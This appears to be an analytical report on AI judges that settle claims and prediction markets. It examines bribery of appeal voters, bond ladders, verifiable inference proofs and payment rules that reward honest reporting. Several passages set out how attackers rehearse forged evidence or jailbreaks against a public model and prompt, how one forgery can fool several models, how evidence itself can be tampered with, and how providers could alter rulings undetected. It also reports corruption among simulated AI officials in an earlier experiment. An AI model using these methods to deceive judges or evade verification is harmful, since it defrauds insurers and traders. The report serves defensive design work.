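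Each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs, so the true rate behind Claude's 0% could be as high as about 30%. The three systems also differed in the number of agents, their roles and the economy, so we can't tell from the experiment which rule made the difference. Human reviewers checked 200 segments and disagreed with 18% of Gemini's flags. Gemini missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, so Vedanta and Kumaraguru consider their figures slightly conservative. But a single false flag makes a whole run count as corrupt, so the rates in the table could still be too high.

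The experiment involved no real money, and no outsider tried to buy a ruling. The agents were acting out institutions with goals of their own, and some of the corruption they described was between simulated officials. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of what a bribe would cost or how often an offer would change an AI judge's decision. But it does give operators a reason to test models in the role they will have, with the same powers and oversight. Light safeguards, such as written rules against bribes and collusion, did not reliably prevent severe failures in the experiment.

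### A ladder of bonds

Appeals let people who know a ruling is wrong stake their own money on overturning it. In one common design, the two sides must take turns posting bonds, each larger than the last, to continue the dispute. A side that stops loses its bonds to the other. If neither stops, a final panel decides and the winner takes the loser's bonds.

Suppose the AI judge has approved the merchant's false $100,000 claim, and an independent challenger disputes it. Each bond is twice the one before.

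| Step | Who posts | New bond | Merchant's total | Challenger's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Challenger | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 2 | Merchant | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 3 | Challenger | $4,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 | Merchant | $8,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 5 | Challenger | $16,000 | $10,000 | $21,000 |
| 6 | Merchant | $32,000 | $42,000 | $21,000 |

If the panel is right 95% of the time, a merchant who takes the dispute all the way to the panel loses about $34,000 on average. A merchant who expects the challenger to keep going will therefore give up immediately, and the challenger will have risked only $1,000.

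The ladder fails if the challenger runs out of money. A challenger with $10,000 can afford steps 1 and 3 but not step 5. A merchant who knows this posts $8,000 at step 4, keeps the $100,000 and collects $5,000 from a challenger who was telling the truth, so a challenger who foresees this will not take step 1.

It also fails if the challenger doubts the panel. A challenger who takes the dispute all the way to the panel stands to win $42,000 or lose $21,000, so doing so is worthwhile only if the panel has at least a one in three chance of ruling correctly. Someone who expected UMA's voters to choose "Yes" in the Ukraine minerals market had a similar reason not to dispute that answer, however clear the facts were. The merchant, who also stands to win the claim, would profit on average from going to the panel unless it was right at least 74% of the time. Two more steps would lower that figure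 to 52%, but the challenger would then need $85,000.

*Proposal for a trust-minimized price oracle*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes an escalating dispute process that needs no panel. Anyone who reports a price must also offer to buy and sell at that price. In the post's example, a manipulator reports that ether costs $1,500 when the true price is $3,000, and offers 0.1 ether for sale. A disputer buys it for $150, makes a $150 profit, and must post a new price with 50% more collateral. By the time the manipulator reports the same false price again, the amount at risk has grown by 50% twice, so the manipulator loses $337.50 on the second attempt and about $3,800 on the fifth.

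The disputer doesn't have to trust anyone's judgement, because the profit comes from buying real ether at half price. A claim about a flood still needs a panel, because there is nothing to buy. The designers acknowledge that losses have no provable limit when the price decides a yes-or-no bet. The proposal also needs at least one honest or self-interested disputer to get a transaction recorded in time, and an attacker might be able to block that transaction. Because disputers have limited money, the designers allow the collateral to stop growing after a certain point.

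### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

If the last appeal goes to human voters, the merchant can try to bribe them. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes bribes for obeying instructions from bribes that are due only if the attack succeeds. A merchant who pays for obedience can waste the whole budget on an attack that fails. Paying only on success avoids this, but voters have to believe the attack will succeed.

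Andrew Miller, a computer scientist, devised an offer that pays only if the attack fails. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, explains it in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015). Suppose 101 people vote on whether the warehouse flooded, and everyone who sides with the majority receives a reward *P* of $100. The correct answer is "No". The merchant promises to pay each "Yes" voter $101 if "No" wins. The extra dollar is the epsilon, a mathematical term for a small amount.

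| Your vote | If "No" wins | If "Yes" wins |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | $100 | $0 |
| "Yes", without the offer | $0 | $100 |
| "Yes", with the offer | $101 | $100 |

With the offer, voting "Yes" pays more whichever answer wins. If all the voters reason this way, "Yes" wins and the merchant pays nothing. The merchant only has to prove that the money is available. At most 50 people can vote "Yes" and still lose, so $5,050 locked in a smart contract is enough.

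The voters don't have to trust the merchant to pay them. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) study smart contracts that check whether people running a blockchain have followed a briber's instructions and then pay them automatically. A similar contract could read the results of a public vote, including a UMA vote once voters have revealed their choices. Because UMA's penalty is low, an attacker could guarantee to cover the losses of voters with 10 million staked tokens for little more than $5,100.

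The table leaves out voters who think their own vote might decide the result. A commenter on LessWrong's *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* objects that "Yes" is then no longer clearly the better vote. If the other 100 voters split evenly, the last voter wins and earns $100 either way, so the offer adds nothing. A voter who would lose money from a false ruling, for example because the token's price would fall, should then vote "No".

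This protection weakens as the number of voters grows, because each one is less likely to decide the result. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that an attacker may be able to bribe many small participants in a blockchain for much less than they will lose together. Suppose 1,000 voters each own $1,000 of tokens, and a false ruling would cut the price by 20%, a total loss of $200,000. If each voter has only a 1% chance of changing the result, voting falsely costs that voter $2 on average. Leaving slashing aside, an attacker could bribe 600 of them with $3 each, for $1,800.

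Rivals can make the attack more expensive. If traders on the other side promise $101 to everyone who votes "No" and loses, each voter earns the most by voting for the side they expect to lose, so the merchant can no longer count on winning without paying. Real voters may also refuse bribes because they care about the truth. Buterin noted that Bitcoin was vulnerable to a similar offer in theory but had survived in practice, and suggested that voting schemes might too. These calculations show what the rules permit but don't estimate how often voters would accept a bribe.

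### Making the bribe more expensive

One defense, which Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, is to take more from the losing side when a vote is close. If a narrow defeat cost each losing voter a $10,000 deposit, the merchant would have to promise more than $10,100 per person and prove access to about $505,000. The attack would still cost nothing if it succeeded, but fewer people could attempt it.

Buterin also considered letting each round of voting decide who had deserved a reward in the previous round. If voters expect someone to pay for a false result in one later round, they have a reason to go along with an attacker in all the rounds before it, so the attacker would not need to control every future round. Buterin's *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015) states the general problem that a system can be secure against attackers up to a certain size and still cost nothing to attack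 for someone large enough to win.

The Chainlink 2.0 white paper proposes sending appeals to a different body. In its example, 100 operators of the network's computers each deposit $20,000 and report an answer. Any of them can then raise an alarm with a second group. If that group agrees that the majority was wrong, the operators who reported the false answer lose their deposits. All of that money goes to one operator who raised the alarm, and if several did, it goes to whoever comes first in a randomly chosen order. A false result needs at least 51 false reports, so the reward is at least $1.02 million.

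A briber therefore has to offer every operator about $1 million to stay silent, or about $100 million in total, although the deposits add up to only $2 million. If the operators shared the reward equally, each would expect only about $10,000 from an alarm, and bribes would be far cheaper. With *n* operators and a deposit of *d* each, the briber must pay more than *dn*²/2, so tripling the number of operators to 300 raises the cost to $900 million. Chainlink argues that this protects against several types of bribe, including p + epsilon, but described the formal proof as unfinished.

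The $100 million figure holds only if the operators are independent. If ten companies ran ten computers each, a briber would have to pay only ten companies to stay silent, for a total of about $10 million. The figure also depends on the second group ruling correctly, as Chainlink assumes it will. A briber who could buy three of its five members for $1 million each would need only $3 million. Chainlink suggests choosing experienced members, paying them well and letting them use extra data and human experts, which is affordable if appeals are rare.

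Operators who use AI models to decide what to report can be deceived as well as bribed. If all 100 ran the same model, one forged document could make them all give the same wrong answer, and nobody would know to raise the alarm. The large reward helps only if somebody checks the evidence in another way.

The first version Chainlink released was much more modest. It used 25 million of the company's LINK tokens to back one price, ether in dollars, and rewarded people for taking part in an alert system.

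### Who is legally responsible?

American law makes exchanges responsible for what they list. Under eCFR's *Core Principle 3*, a registered exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The rule makes no exception for contracts that a model settles, so an exchange could not avoid it by using an AI judge.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, issued an advisory on event contracts on 12 March 2026. The advisory created no new obligations, as Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions on Prediction Markets* notes. According to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, it tells exchanges to describe how each contract will settle, name the data sources, and assess how reliable, objective and resistant to manipulation those sources are. It also reminds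 them to monitor trading in real time and warns about contracts that depend on one person or a small group, such as referees. The advisory was mainly about sports, but an exchange that used an AI judge would probably have to assess the model in the same way as its data sources.

In June the agency proposed going further for contracts on certain subjects, including war, terrorism and gaming. CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) would let the agency consider weaknesses in settlement when deciding whether such a contract is against the public interest. The agency would also consider whether a ban would push traders to less supervised foreign markets. It has taken steps to codify its authority over contracts on sports, politics and culture, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

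Traders can be liable too. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* describes a February 2026 reminder that the CFTC can pursue fraud, manipulation and insider trading on any registered exchange. This threat raises the expected penalty only for people investigators can identify. The Mango Markets case also showed how hard it can be to prove fraud against someone who changed a price without making a false statement.

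In AI-assisted arbitration, a human arbitrator signs the award. "No case is decided solely by AI", according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. Each party first confirms that the model has summarised its submissions accurately. The model then drafts an award with citations to the record, and the arbitrator reviews it, makes any changes and issues it. The parties' check of the summaries can reveal an argument the model missed, but not a forged invoice it summarised accurately.

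American courts generally protect arbitrators from lawsuits over their decisions, so a party who loses because of a wrong award usually can't recover the money from the arbitrator. The arbitrator can still lose reputation and future work, much like the well-paid officials in Becker and Stigler's scheme. That risk is a reason to refuse a bribe, but it is less of a reason to spend hours checking a convincing draft if nobody is likely to discover a mistake.

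## Does fixing the model and its instructions in advance protect the judge?

In January 2026, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposed that every prediction-market contract should have its own AI judge. The person who creates the contract would choose one dated version of a language model, write the prompt and list the sources the model may consult. A blockchain would record these choices before trading opened, and the same model would run with the same prompt at settlement. Anyone who disliked the arrangement could decline to trade.

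In the essay, which a16z crypto published, Hall argues that such a judge has no stake in the outcome because it owns no UMA tokens and has no bets, and that nobody can rewrite its instructions after seeing which side is ahead. Hall compares UMA's voters with the committees that decide whether a borrower has defaulted, which determines whether credit default swaps pay out. Major traders of these swaps sit on the committees, and critics have complained of secrecy and conflicts of interest.

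Hall accepts that models make mistakes but thinks traders can allow for them: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." If everyone knows that a model will wrongly answer "No", "No" contracts will trade at close to $1 and nobody can make much by buying them. This works only where informed people set a price. A merchant who learns that an insurer's judge accepts a certain kind of forged invoice still collects the full $100,000, and the insurer has no market price that would reveal the flaw.

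Fixing the instructions in advance also fixes any mistakes in them. Hall describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end, which relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website did not change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. An AI judge instructed to rely on that website would have ruled the same way. Careful drafting would prevent some of these cases, but Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, from Hall's research group, concedes that even perfectly worded contracts cannot account for major changes in the world.

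Hall works with the research lab of the investment firm a16z and advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. The Block reports that the firm's crypto fund has also backed Gensyn. Gensyn's platform Delphi is the system in use that most closely resembles Hall's proposal.

### Rehearsing against a public model

Vitalik Buterin had described the main difficulty two years earlier, in the essay *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications* (2024). If the model is closed, outsiders cannot check how it works and have to trust whoever runs it. If it is open, an attacker can download it, perfect an attack in private and then use it on the live system.

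Hall's proposal would also give an attacker the prompt and the list of sources. The merchant with the forged flood papers could test different versions privately, at about $120 per thousand attempts, and file only the one that worked. A closed commercial model doesn't prevent this, because anyone can pay to use it. Its provider might notice the tests and block the account, though. With an open model, nobody else sees the tests, and the attacker can use the model's internal calculations to guide the search for a version that works.

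Buterin wrote about the subject again on 13 September 2025, after a demonstration that a new ChatGPT feature could leak private data. According to ForkLog, he wrote that if an AI allocates funding, people will put a jailbreak (text that makes a model ignore its restrictions) and a demand for all the money wherever they can.

Operators cannot count on better training to solve this soon. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a decade of research made slow progress even on toy problems, such as tiny changes to an image that make a model misread it. Newer models resist known attacks much better, but the automated attacker Shade still succeeded against them when it was allowed practice attempts.

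An operator could instead keep the model or its prompt secret. Attackers would then have to learn by filing real claims, which costs them fees and bonds and risks detection. But an employee could sell the prompt, and traders could not tell whether the operator used the same one for everybody. An attack that beats one model also often works on others, so an attacker could practice on a public model and have a fair chance against a hidden one.

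### What a proof of the model's run establishes

Cryptography can remove part of the need to trust the provider. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. This commitment fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the provider also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing the private information behind it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that the proof usually shows that a model of the declared design, with the committed weights, produced this output from this input.

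Such a proof would stop an operator from secretly switching models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money without customers noticing, including running a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, shortening the model's reasoning and changing its hidden prompt. A cheaper substitute might be easier to fool, and traders who had checked the named model would be relying on tests of a different model.

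The proof does not show that the committed model is a good judge or that its input was true. If the merchant's forged papers lead the model to the wrong ruling, the operator can still produce a valid proof of that ruling.

Proofs now take much less computation than they once did, but they are still slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. Its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for a full zero-knowledge proof that took 388 seconds to generate. Song's system needed about 450 seconds of graphics-processor time for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and an ordinary processor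 can check the result in about 10 milliseconds. That delay could easily be acceptable for a $100,000 claim, but leading models are far larger than Qwen3-0.6B.

By default, Song's proofs also allow a provider to break the committed rule for choosing tokens in just under half of a response. Song chose this threshold to catch providers who save money by doing less computation. The tolerance matters more for a judge than for most uses, because a ruling can depend on one word. An operator who changed "No" to "Yes" in a 1,000-token ruling might alter only one token, and the proof checks only a random sample of tokens. Song says the system does not protect against small changes to the output. Lowering the threshold to 10% would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive and would still allow a one-token change.

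For an open model, rerunning the whole computation is a stricter test. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, a response to Hall, argued that AI judges could fix prediction markets only if their decisions were reproducible. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* describes two kinds of judge on Delphi. Closed models such as GPT-5.3 and Claude 4.6 can search the web, but nobody can repeat their runs exactly. Open models run in a controlled environment that produces a receipt recording the model, the full prompt and a fingerprint of the computation. Anyone can rerun the model and check whether the fingerprint matches.

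With an open model, however, the market's creator looks up the facts and adds them to the prompt. In Gensyn's example, a market is about whether oil will exceed $120 a barrel. The creator enters a price of $107, the model outputs "No", and the receipt confirms the computation. If the creator had entered $121, the model would have output "Yes" with an equally valid receipt. Gensyn describes the wrong price as a mistake, but creators keep a position in their own markets and could enter one deliberately. Traders can check the figure against the listed source if it still shows the price from the relevant moment.

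Gensyn also advises traders to look for creators who have settled all their markets, but a creator with that record may still have settled some of them incorrectly.

### How large a majority should overturn the model?

If voters can overrule the AI judge, an attacker may target the vote instead. In July 2026 Gensyn published a mathematical argument that an AI judge makes such a vote harder to corrupt. The company builds and runs AI judges, so it benefits if people accept the argument.

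In its model, the AI judge reports an answer, and token holders can overturn the report by voting. Let *ε* be the probability that the report is wrong and *α* the share of the vote required to overturn it. An attacker controls part of the vote and everyone else votes honestly.

An attacker needs a share of *α* to overturn a correct report. To stop honest voters from correcting a wrong one, the attacker only needs a share above 1 − *α*, because that leaves the honest voters with less than *α*.

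Gensyn measures the ease of each attack as 1 minus the share it requires, then multiplies this by the probability that the report is right or wrong. Attacking a correct report scores (1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*), and defending a wrong one scores *εα*. The system's vulnerability is the larger of the two:

max{(1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*), *εα*}.

Raising the threshold lowers the first score and raises the second, so the larger one is smallest where they are equal:

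(1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*) = *εα*, which gives *α* = 1 − *ε*.

The vulnerability at that threshold is *ε*(1 − *ε*). For a judge that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

| Threshold | Votes to overturn a correct report | Votes to defend a wrong report | Vulnerability if *ε* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | just over 50% | 0.475 |
| 65% | 65% | just over 35% | 0.333 |
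| 80% | 80% | just over 20% | 0.190 |
| 95% | 95% | just over 5% | 0.048 |
| 99% | 99% | just over 1% | 0.050 |

This calculation requires what Gensyn calls credible neutrality, where the report depends on the truth and the state of the world but not on who has bet what. A human proposer who has bet on "Yes" fails this condition, so the designer must prepare for any error rate from 0 to 1. The vulnerability is 1 − *α* if the report is always right and *α* if it is always wrong. The larger of these is at least 1/2 at every threshold, and equals 1/2 only when the threshold is 50%.

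Gensyn concludes that UMA's 50% threshold is the best that UMA's design allows, but Gensyn's model only loosely matches UMA. UMA had raised its threshold to 65% more than a year earlier. It also holds another vote when no answer reaches 65%, whereas in Gensyn's model the original report stands.

An attack's chance of success depends on how many votes the attacker has, so a vulnerability of 0.0475 does not mean a 4.75% chance. A judge that flips a coin is wrong half the time, yet it scores 0.25 at a 50% threshold, which is half the lowest vulnerability that can be guaranteed for a system whose reports bettors can influence. The best threshold is 95% only because Gensyn takes the larger of the two scores. If the designer added them instead, the total would be 0.095 at a threshold of 95% and 0.05 at 100%, so the best rule would require unanimity. The shares of the vote in the table don't depend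 on this choice and are more useful to a designer.

### Waiting for the judge to err

If correcting a report takes 95% of the vote, someone with just over 5% can keep any wrong report in place, even one they did nothing to cause. Suppose the judge settles 1,000 markets and gets 50 wrong. After each wrong report, most traders expect a correction, so contracts on the reported side trade at 20 cents. The attacker buys 10,000 of them for $2,000, blocks the correction and collects $10,000. The profit is $8,000 per wrong report and $400,000 in all, and the attacker can use the same votes every time.

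Whether this is profitable depends on the price of the votes, which Gensyn's formula omits. At the value Barron's reported in May 2026, 5% of all UMA tokens cost about $2.3 million. A buyer who later sold them for 10% less would lose $230,000, well below the $400,000 profit. The formula gives the same vulnerability whether those tokens protect $1,000 or $1 billion, so it can't be used to determine how much money a judge can safely control.

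A 95% threshold also makes wrong reports hard to correct even when nobody is attacking. If each honest voter has a 90% chance of recognising that a report is wrong, about 90% will vote to overturn it and the wrong report will stand. More than 95% of UMA's voters do sometimes agree, but they have a financial reason to join the majority.

The average error rate can also mislead the designer. Kota's best combination of models was wrong on 42% of questions about companies. A designer who assumed a 5% error rate and set the threshold at 95% would have a vulnerability of 0.42 × 0.95 = 0.40 on those questions. If the judge is an open model that always gives the same answer to the same input, an attacker can do even better by running it beforehand to see whether it will be wrong.

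Gensyn acknowledges that models have learnable patterns of error, which make an attack cheaper for someone who can target a particular wrong answer. Where a question has many possible answers, the designer can use a smaller number, *ε*\*, the highest probability of any wrong answer (or group of answers) from which one attacker could profit. The best threshold becomes

*α* = (1 − *ε*)/(1 − *ε* + *ε*\*).

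If a judge with a 5% error rate spreads its mistakes evenly over ten wrong answers, and an attacker must choose one of them in advance, *ε*\* is 0.5% and the vulnerability falls to about 0.005. Spreading the mistakes doesn't help with a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, or against an attacker who waits for the report before choosing a side.

Gensyn also suggests tying the threshold to the model's stated confidence, so that overturning a report made with 99% confidence would take 99% of the vote. The company warns that this is safe only if the confidence is accurate and bettors cannot influence it. A convincing forgery would violate both conditions by making the judge confident in a false answer, which the attacker could then defend with just over 1% of the vote.

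Gensyn's definition of neutrality does not rule out altered evidence. Suppose a bettor heats the thermometer that an AI judge reads. The judge is still neutral under the definition because it responds only to the thermometer, which is part of the state of the world. But the bet has influenced the judge's report through the evidence, and *ε* in that market may be close to one. Gensyn treats robust data as a separate requirement and leaves most of the work on it for later.

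On Delphi's verifiable tier, bets can influence the report more directly. The market's creator holds a position in it and supplies the data at settlement, when everyone's positions are known. Even if the model is neutral, the report depends on someone with a stake in the outcome. By Gensyn's own argument, such a system cannot guarantee anything better than 1/2 unless someone independent supplies the data.

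### Drawing the judge at random

An attacker who doesn't know which model will rule has to prepare evidence that works on several. This helps only if the operator stops accepting evidence before drawing the model. Otherwise the attacker can wait and adapt the evidence to the model drawn.

Suppose the operator draws one of five models with equal probability. A forged document fools the model it was written for 90% of the time and each of the others 50% of the time, which is plausible given the results of Gray Swan's contest. The attacker's chance of success is then (0.9 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 58%. The gang with the false flood claims would spend about $4,310 on attempts per wrong ruling, up from $2,778 but still far below a $20,000 payment. The gang could also test its documents on all five models and keep only those that fool most of them.

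Drawing the model at random can reduce security if some of the models are weak. If the best model accepts 1% of forgeries and the other four accept 20%, a randomly drawn model accepts 16.2% on average. An operator should include only models of similar strength, or use the best one every time if attackers cannot rehearse against it.

*Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* describes how GenLayer, a blockchain project, uses a panel instead of a single judge. For each transaction, it randomly selects five validators, the participants who run the models. At least three must agree, and anyone who posts a bond can appeal to a larger panel. Each validator is also supposed to rephrase and filter the input in its own way, so wording that fools one model may reach another in a different form. The description does not mention closing the evidence before the draw.

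GenLayer bases its case on the jury theorem, which holds that a majority of independent judges is more reliable than one judge if each is right more often than not. If a forged document has an independent 30% chance of fooling each model, it has only a 16% chance of fooling at least three of five. But if the chance is 60% for each model, the document fools the panel 68% of the time, and a larger panel on appeal would be fooled even more often. Real models also share some errors, which weakens the panel's protection in the 30% case.

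GenLayer gives no measured success rates for attacks on its panels. The panels may soon have more cases to decide. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that a consortium led by the GenLayer Foundation launched a standard on 10 July 2026 for disputes between AI agents that trade for people or businesses.

According to Cointelegraph, Buterin proposed an alternative in which anyone could contribute a model to an open market of competing models. Anyone could also trigger a spot check, which a human jury would evaluate. Contributors would not have to reveal their prompts, because the jury could judge the results. The scheme's security would then depend on how often people asked for checks and whether anyone could bribe the jury.

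### Keeping part of the test secret

An operator could publish most of the judge's instructions and hide the rest while the parties can still submit evidence. For a flood claim, the operator might hide an instruction to compare the water marks in different photographs or to check an invoice number with the supplier. The operator would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden instructions before accepting claims and reveal the instructions after the ruling, so that anyone could confirm that the operator had not changed them to suit one side.

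*zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses a similar order of events to audit how companies train models. The company commits to its finished model before the auditor chooses the test, so it cannot adjust the model to pass. Claimants should likewise have to commit to their evidence before they learn how an AI judge will test it. *zkLLMPoT*'s proofs, which cover only parts of the model, took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

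The audit is a precedent for the method, but it doesn't show that the method stops people from deceiving AI judges. Hidden questions are also useful only briefly, because claimants learn them once the operator reveals them, and an insider could sell them earlier. Hiding questions conflicts with Hall's aim of letting traders inspect the whole procedure before they bet. As a compromise, the operator could publish the rules that define a correct answer and hide only the checks on the evidence, but traders would still have to trust that the hidden checks were fair until the operator revealed them.

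### Updating the judge under fixed rules

A contract that runs for two years gives attackers two years to test attacks on its judge, while their tools improve. The company that provides a closed model may also withdraw it before settlement. Delphi's contracts cannot change after launch, which protects traders from Gensyn but also makes it hard to replace a judge that turns out to have a serious weakness.

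Hall expects people to keep deciding which models to trust and when to update the standard choices, but under general rules rather than case by case. For example, a contract could name today's model but have an independent body replace it every six months with the model that does best on a published test. The contract could also forbid replacing the model once a dispute has begun. A bettor would then have little chance to choose a judge for a particular case. But the body that runs the test could favour a model with a weakness it knew about, so its members would need the same scrutiny as voters.

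GenLayer leaves updates to its validators, who can add new filters at any time. This avoids relying on a single authority and lets the network respond quickly to a new attack, but it also means nobody can inspect the exact judge before making a claim or bet.

Hall favours using standard models and prompts because they make contracts easier to compare. But a single attack can then work on every contract that uses the same model and prompt, so any limit on automatic payments would have to cover all those contracts together.

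An update can also protect against material that someone planted in a model's training data long before the contract existed. Gensyn's first model whose training outsiders can audit was open-1b, and it is now training another, open-8b. An audit could help find planted material, but it would not prevent prompt injection or forged evidence, and an attacker could rehearse against the finished model as easily as against any other open model.

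## How can claimants be paid so that honesty earns more than manipulation?

Suppose the insurer asks a surveyor to report on the warehouse and pays a $1,000 bonus if its AI judge rates the report as accurate. An honest report gets that rating 80% of the time, while one that exaggerates the damage but reads more convincingly gets it 90% of the time. The surveyor therefore makes $800 on average by being honest and $900 by exaggerating, even if nobody offers a bribe. A payment rule is incentive compatible if each participant earns the most by being honest, provided the others are honest too. This rule isn't incentive compatible because exaggerating earns $100 more on average, and raising the bonus to $10,000 would widen that gap to $1,000.

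The rule fails because the surveyor's report shapes the verdict that sets the surveyor's pay. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, July 2026), a theoretical paper, proposes that a report may inform the decision but "must not write its own answer key". The insurer can let its AI judge read the survey when deciding the claim, but it should base the surveyor's pay on something the survey cannot influence, such as a second inspection by someone who has not seen the survey.

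Della Penna's example is a company that wants to move its software to a new system. The company chooses a contractor based on the plans that contractors submit, then pays the winner according to hidden tests, records of the work and later audits. Running the same model twice, once to choose the contractor and once to mark the work, would not separate the two steps if the marking model still saw the contractor's plan or a summary the contractor had written.

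### A condition for honest advice

Inspecting every warehouse twice would be expensive, so the insurer might let an AI judge mark most surveys and accept some influence. Della Penna works out how much influence a payment rule can tolerate, using four quantities:

- *γ* is the honest margin, the least by which an honest report out-earns a dishonest one, on average, when an ideal verdict sets the pay. Here the ideal verdict is the second inspection.
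- *D* is the adviser's outside interest, the most they could gain elsewhere by swaying the decision.
- *L* is the payment sensitivity, the gap between the highest and lowest payment that the verdict can produce.
- *ε* is the own-report influence, the most by which the probability of any verdict can differ from what it would be under the ideal one. (Gensyn used the same letter for a judge's error rate.)

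Honesty pays best whenever

*γ* > *D* + 2*Lε*.

If the merchant offers the surveyor $300 for a favourable report, *D* is $300. The bonus is $1,000 or nothing, so *L* is $1,000. If a persuasive survey can raise the chance of a good mark by ten percentage points, *ε* is 0.1. To guarantee honesty, the honest margin must then exceed $300 + 2 × $1,000 × 0.1 = $500. If honest surveys match the second inspection 90% of the time and false ones 30%, the margin is $600 and the surveyor does best by telling the truth. If the figures are 80% and 35%, the margin is $450, which is too small for that guarantee. The surveyor might still be honest, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

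The influence term counts twice because a flawed verdict can both take money from an honest adviser and give money to a dishonest one. In an example of Della Penna's, an adviser earns $1 for calling a yes-or-no question correctly, and the two answers are equally likely. The evaluator returns "Yes" 60% of the time, whatever anyone writes. The rule treats an honest report of even odds as a "No", which earns 40 cents on average, while a false show of confidence in "Yes" earns 60 cents. The difference is 2*Lε*, or 20 cents. This adviser has no influence over the evaluator and only needs to know which way it leans, so "own-report influence" is a slightly misleading name for *ε*, which also includes the evaluator's fixed bias.

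An operator can estimate *ε* by changing a report and nothing else, then measuring how far the verdict moves. This gives only a lower bound, since an untried wording might move it further. Della Penna notes that differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to the evaluation, can guarantee an upper bound. But noise also weakens the link between honesty and pay, so it lowers *γ*, and the paper leaves that trade-off for later work.

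### Why a bigger bonus may not help

Multiplying every payment by *c* multiplies both *γ* and *L* by *c*, but leaves the merchant's bribe unchanged. The condition becomes

*c*(*γ* − 2*Lε*) > *D*.

With a margin of 0.45, the bracket is 0.25, so any bonus above $1,200 outweighs the $300 bribe. If flood damage is so hard to assess that the margin is only 0.15, the bracket is 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, and no bonus is large enough, because a larger bonus raises the reward for misleading the evaluator more than the reward for honesty. Scaling the payments also fails if the outside interest grows with them, as it might for a contractor hoping for more work from the same client.

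Random checks reduce *ε*. Suppose the insurer commits to ordering a second inspection for a randomly chosen half of the surveys and basing the bonus on that inspection. The surveyor's influence then counts only half the time, so *ε* falls to 0.05 and the bracket rises to 0.05. To meet the condition, the insurer would have to raise the bonus from $1,000 to more than $6,000 to defeat a $300 bribe, so it would do better to find a more reliable inspector. With the same checks and a margin of 0.45, the original bonus would be enough.

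Della Penna also gives a formula for the share of reports to check, which must exceed

1 − (*γ* − *D*)/(2*Lε*).

The formula gives 25% for a margin of 0.45 and 175% for a margin of 0.15. At the smaller margin, no amount of checking would work with the original bonus, because even with a perfect verdict the reward for honesty would be smaller than the bribe. With payments six times as large, *γ* is 0.9 and *L* is 6, and the formula gives 50%, which agrees with the calculation above. Even with an unlimited bonus, the insurer would have to check more than 25% of surveys. The formula is correct only if *γ* is the margin before subtracting *D*. Della Penna's main theorem uses the same letter for the margin after that subtraction, so putting that number into the formula would subtract *D* twice.

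### Random audits of claims

A claimant's outside interest is the claim itself. Nobody would pay the merchant more than $100,000 to be honest about a $100,000 claim, so most of the financial advantage of honesty has to come from what a liar stands to lose. In Della Penna's scheme, a check only changes which verdict sets the payment, whereas an audit of a claim can also lead to a fine.

Suppose a merchant files a false claim for *v* and the forged papers always fool the AI judge. The insurer audits a random share *a* of claims, and an audit always exposes a forgery. A forger who is caught returns the payment and owes a fine *B*. Lying brings in (1 − *a*)*v* and costs *aB* on average, so it does not pay when

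*a* ≥ *v*/(*v* + *B*).

The table applies this to a claim of $6,000, with each audit costing $400.

| Fine the insurer can collect | Lowest audit rate | Audit cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $400 |
| $2,000 | 75% | $300 |
| $10,000 | 37.5% | $150 |
| $54,000 | 10% | $40 |
| $594,000 | 1% | $4 |

The insurer can't always make up for few audits with a large fine, because it can collect only what the forger owns and the law allows. If the most it can collect is $10,000, forgery stays profitable when the insurer audits fewer than 37.5% of claims, however large the fine in the contract. If the forger can also disappear with the payment, the insurer has to audit before it pays.

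Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse 2% of the honest claimants they audit, an honest claimant loses $120 on average in every row of the table, because the fines rise in inverse proportion to the audit rate. But rarer audits concentrate the losses on fewer people. At an audit rate of 37.5%, about one honest claimant in 133 loses $16,000, while at 1%, one in 5,000 loses $600,000. Most people would consider the system with rarer audits less fair, and a court might refuse to enforce it.

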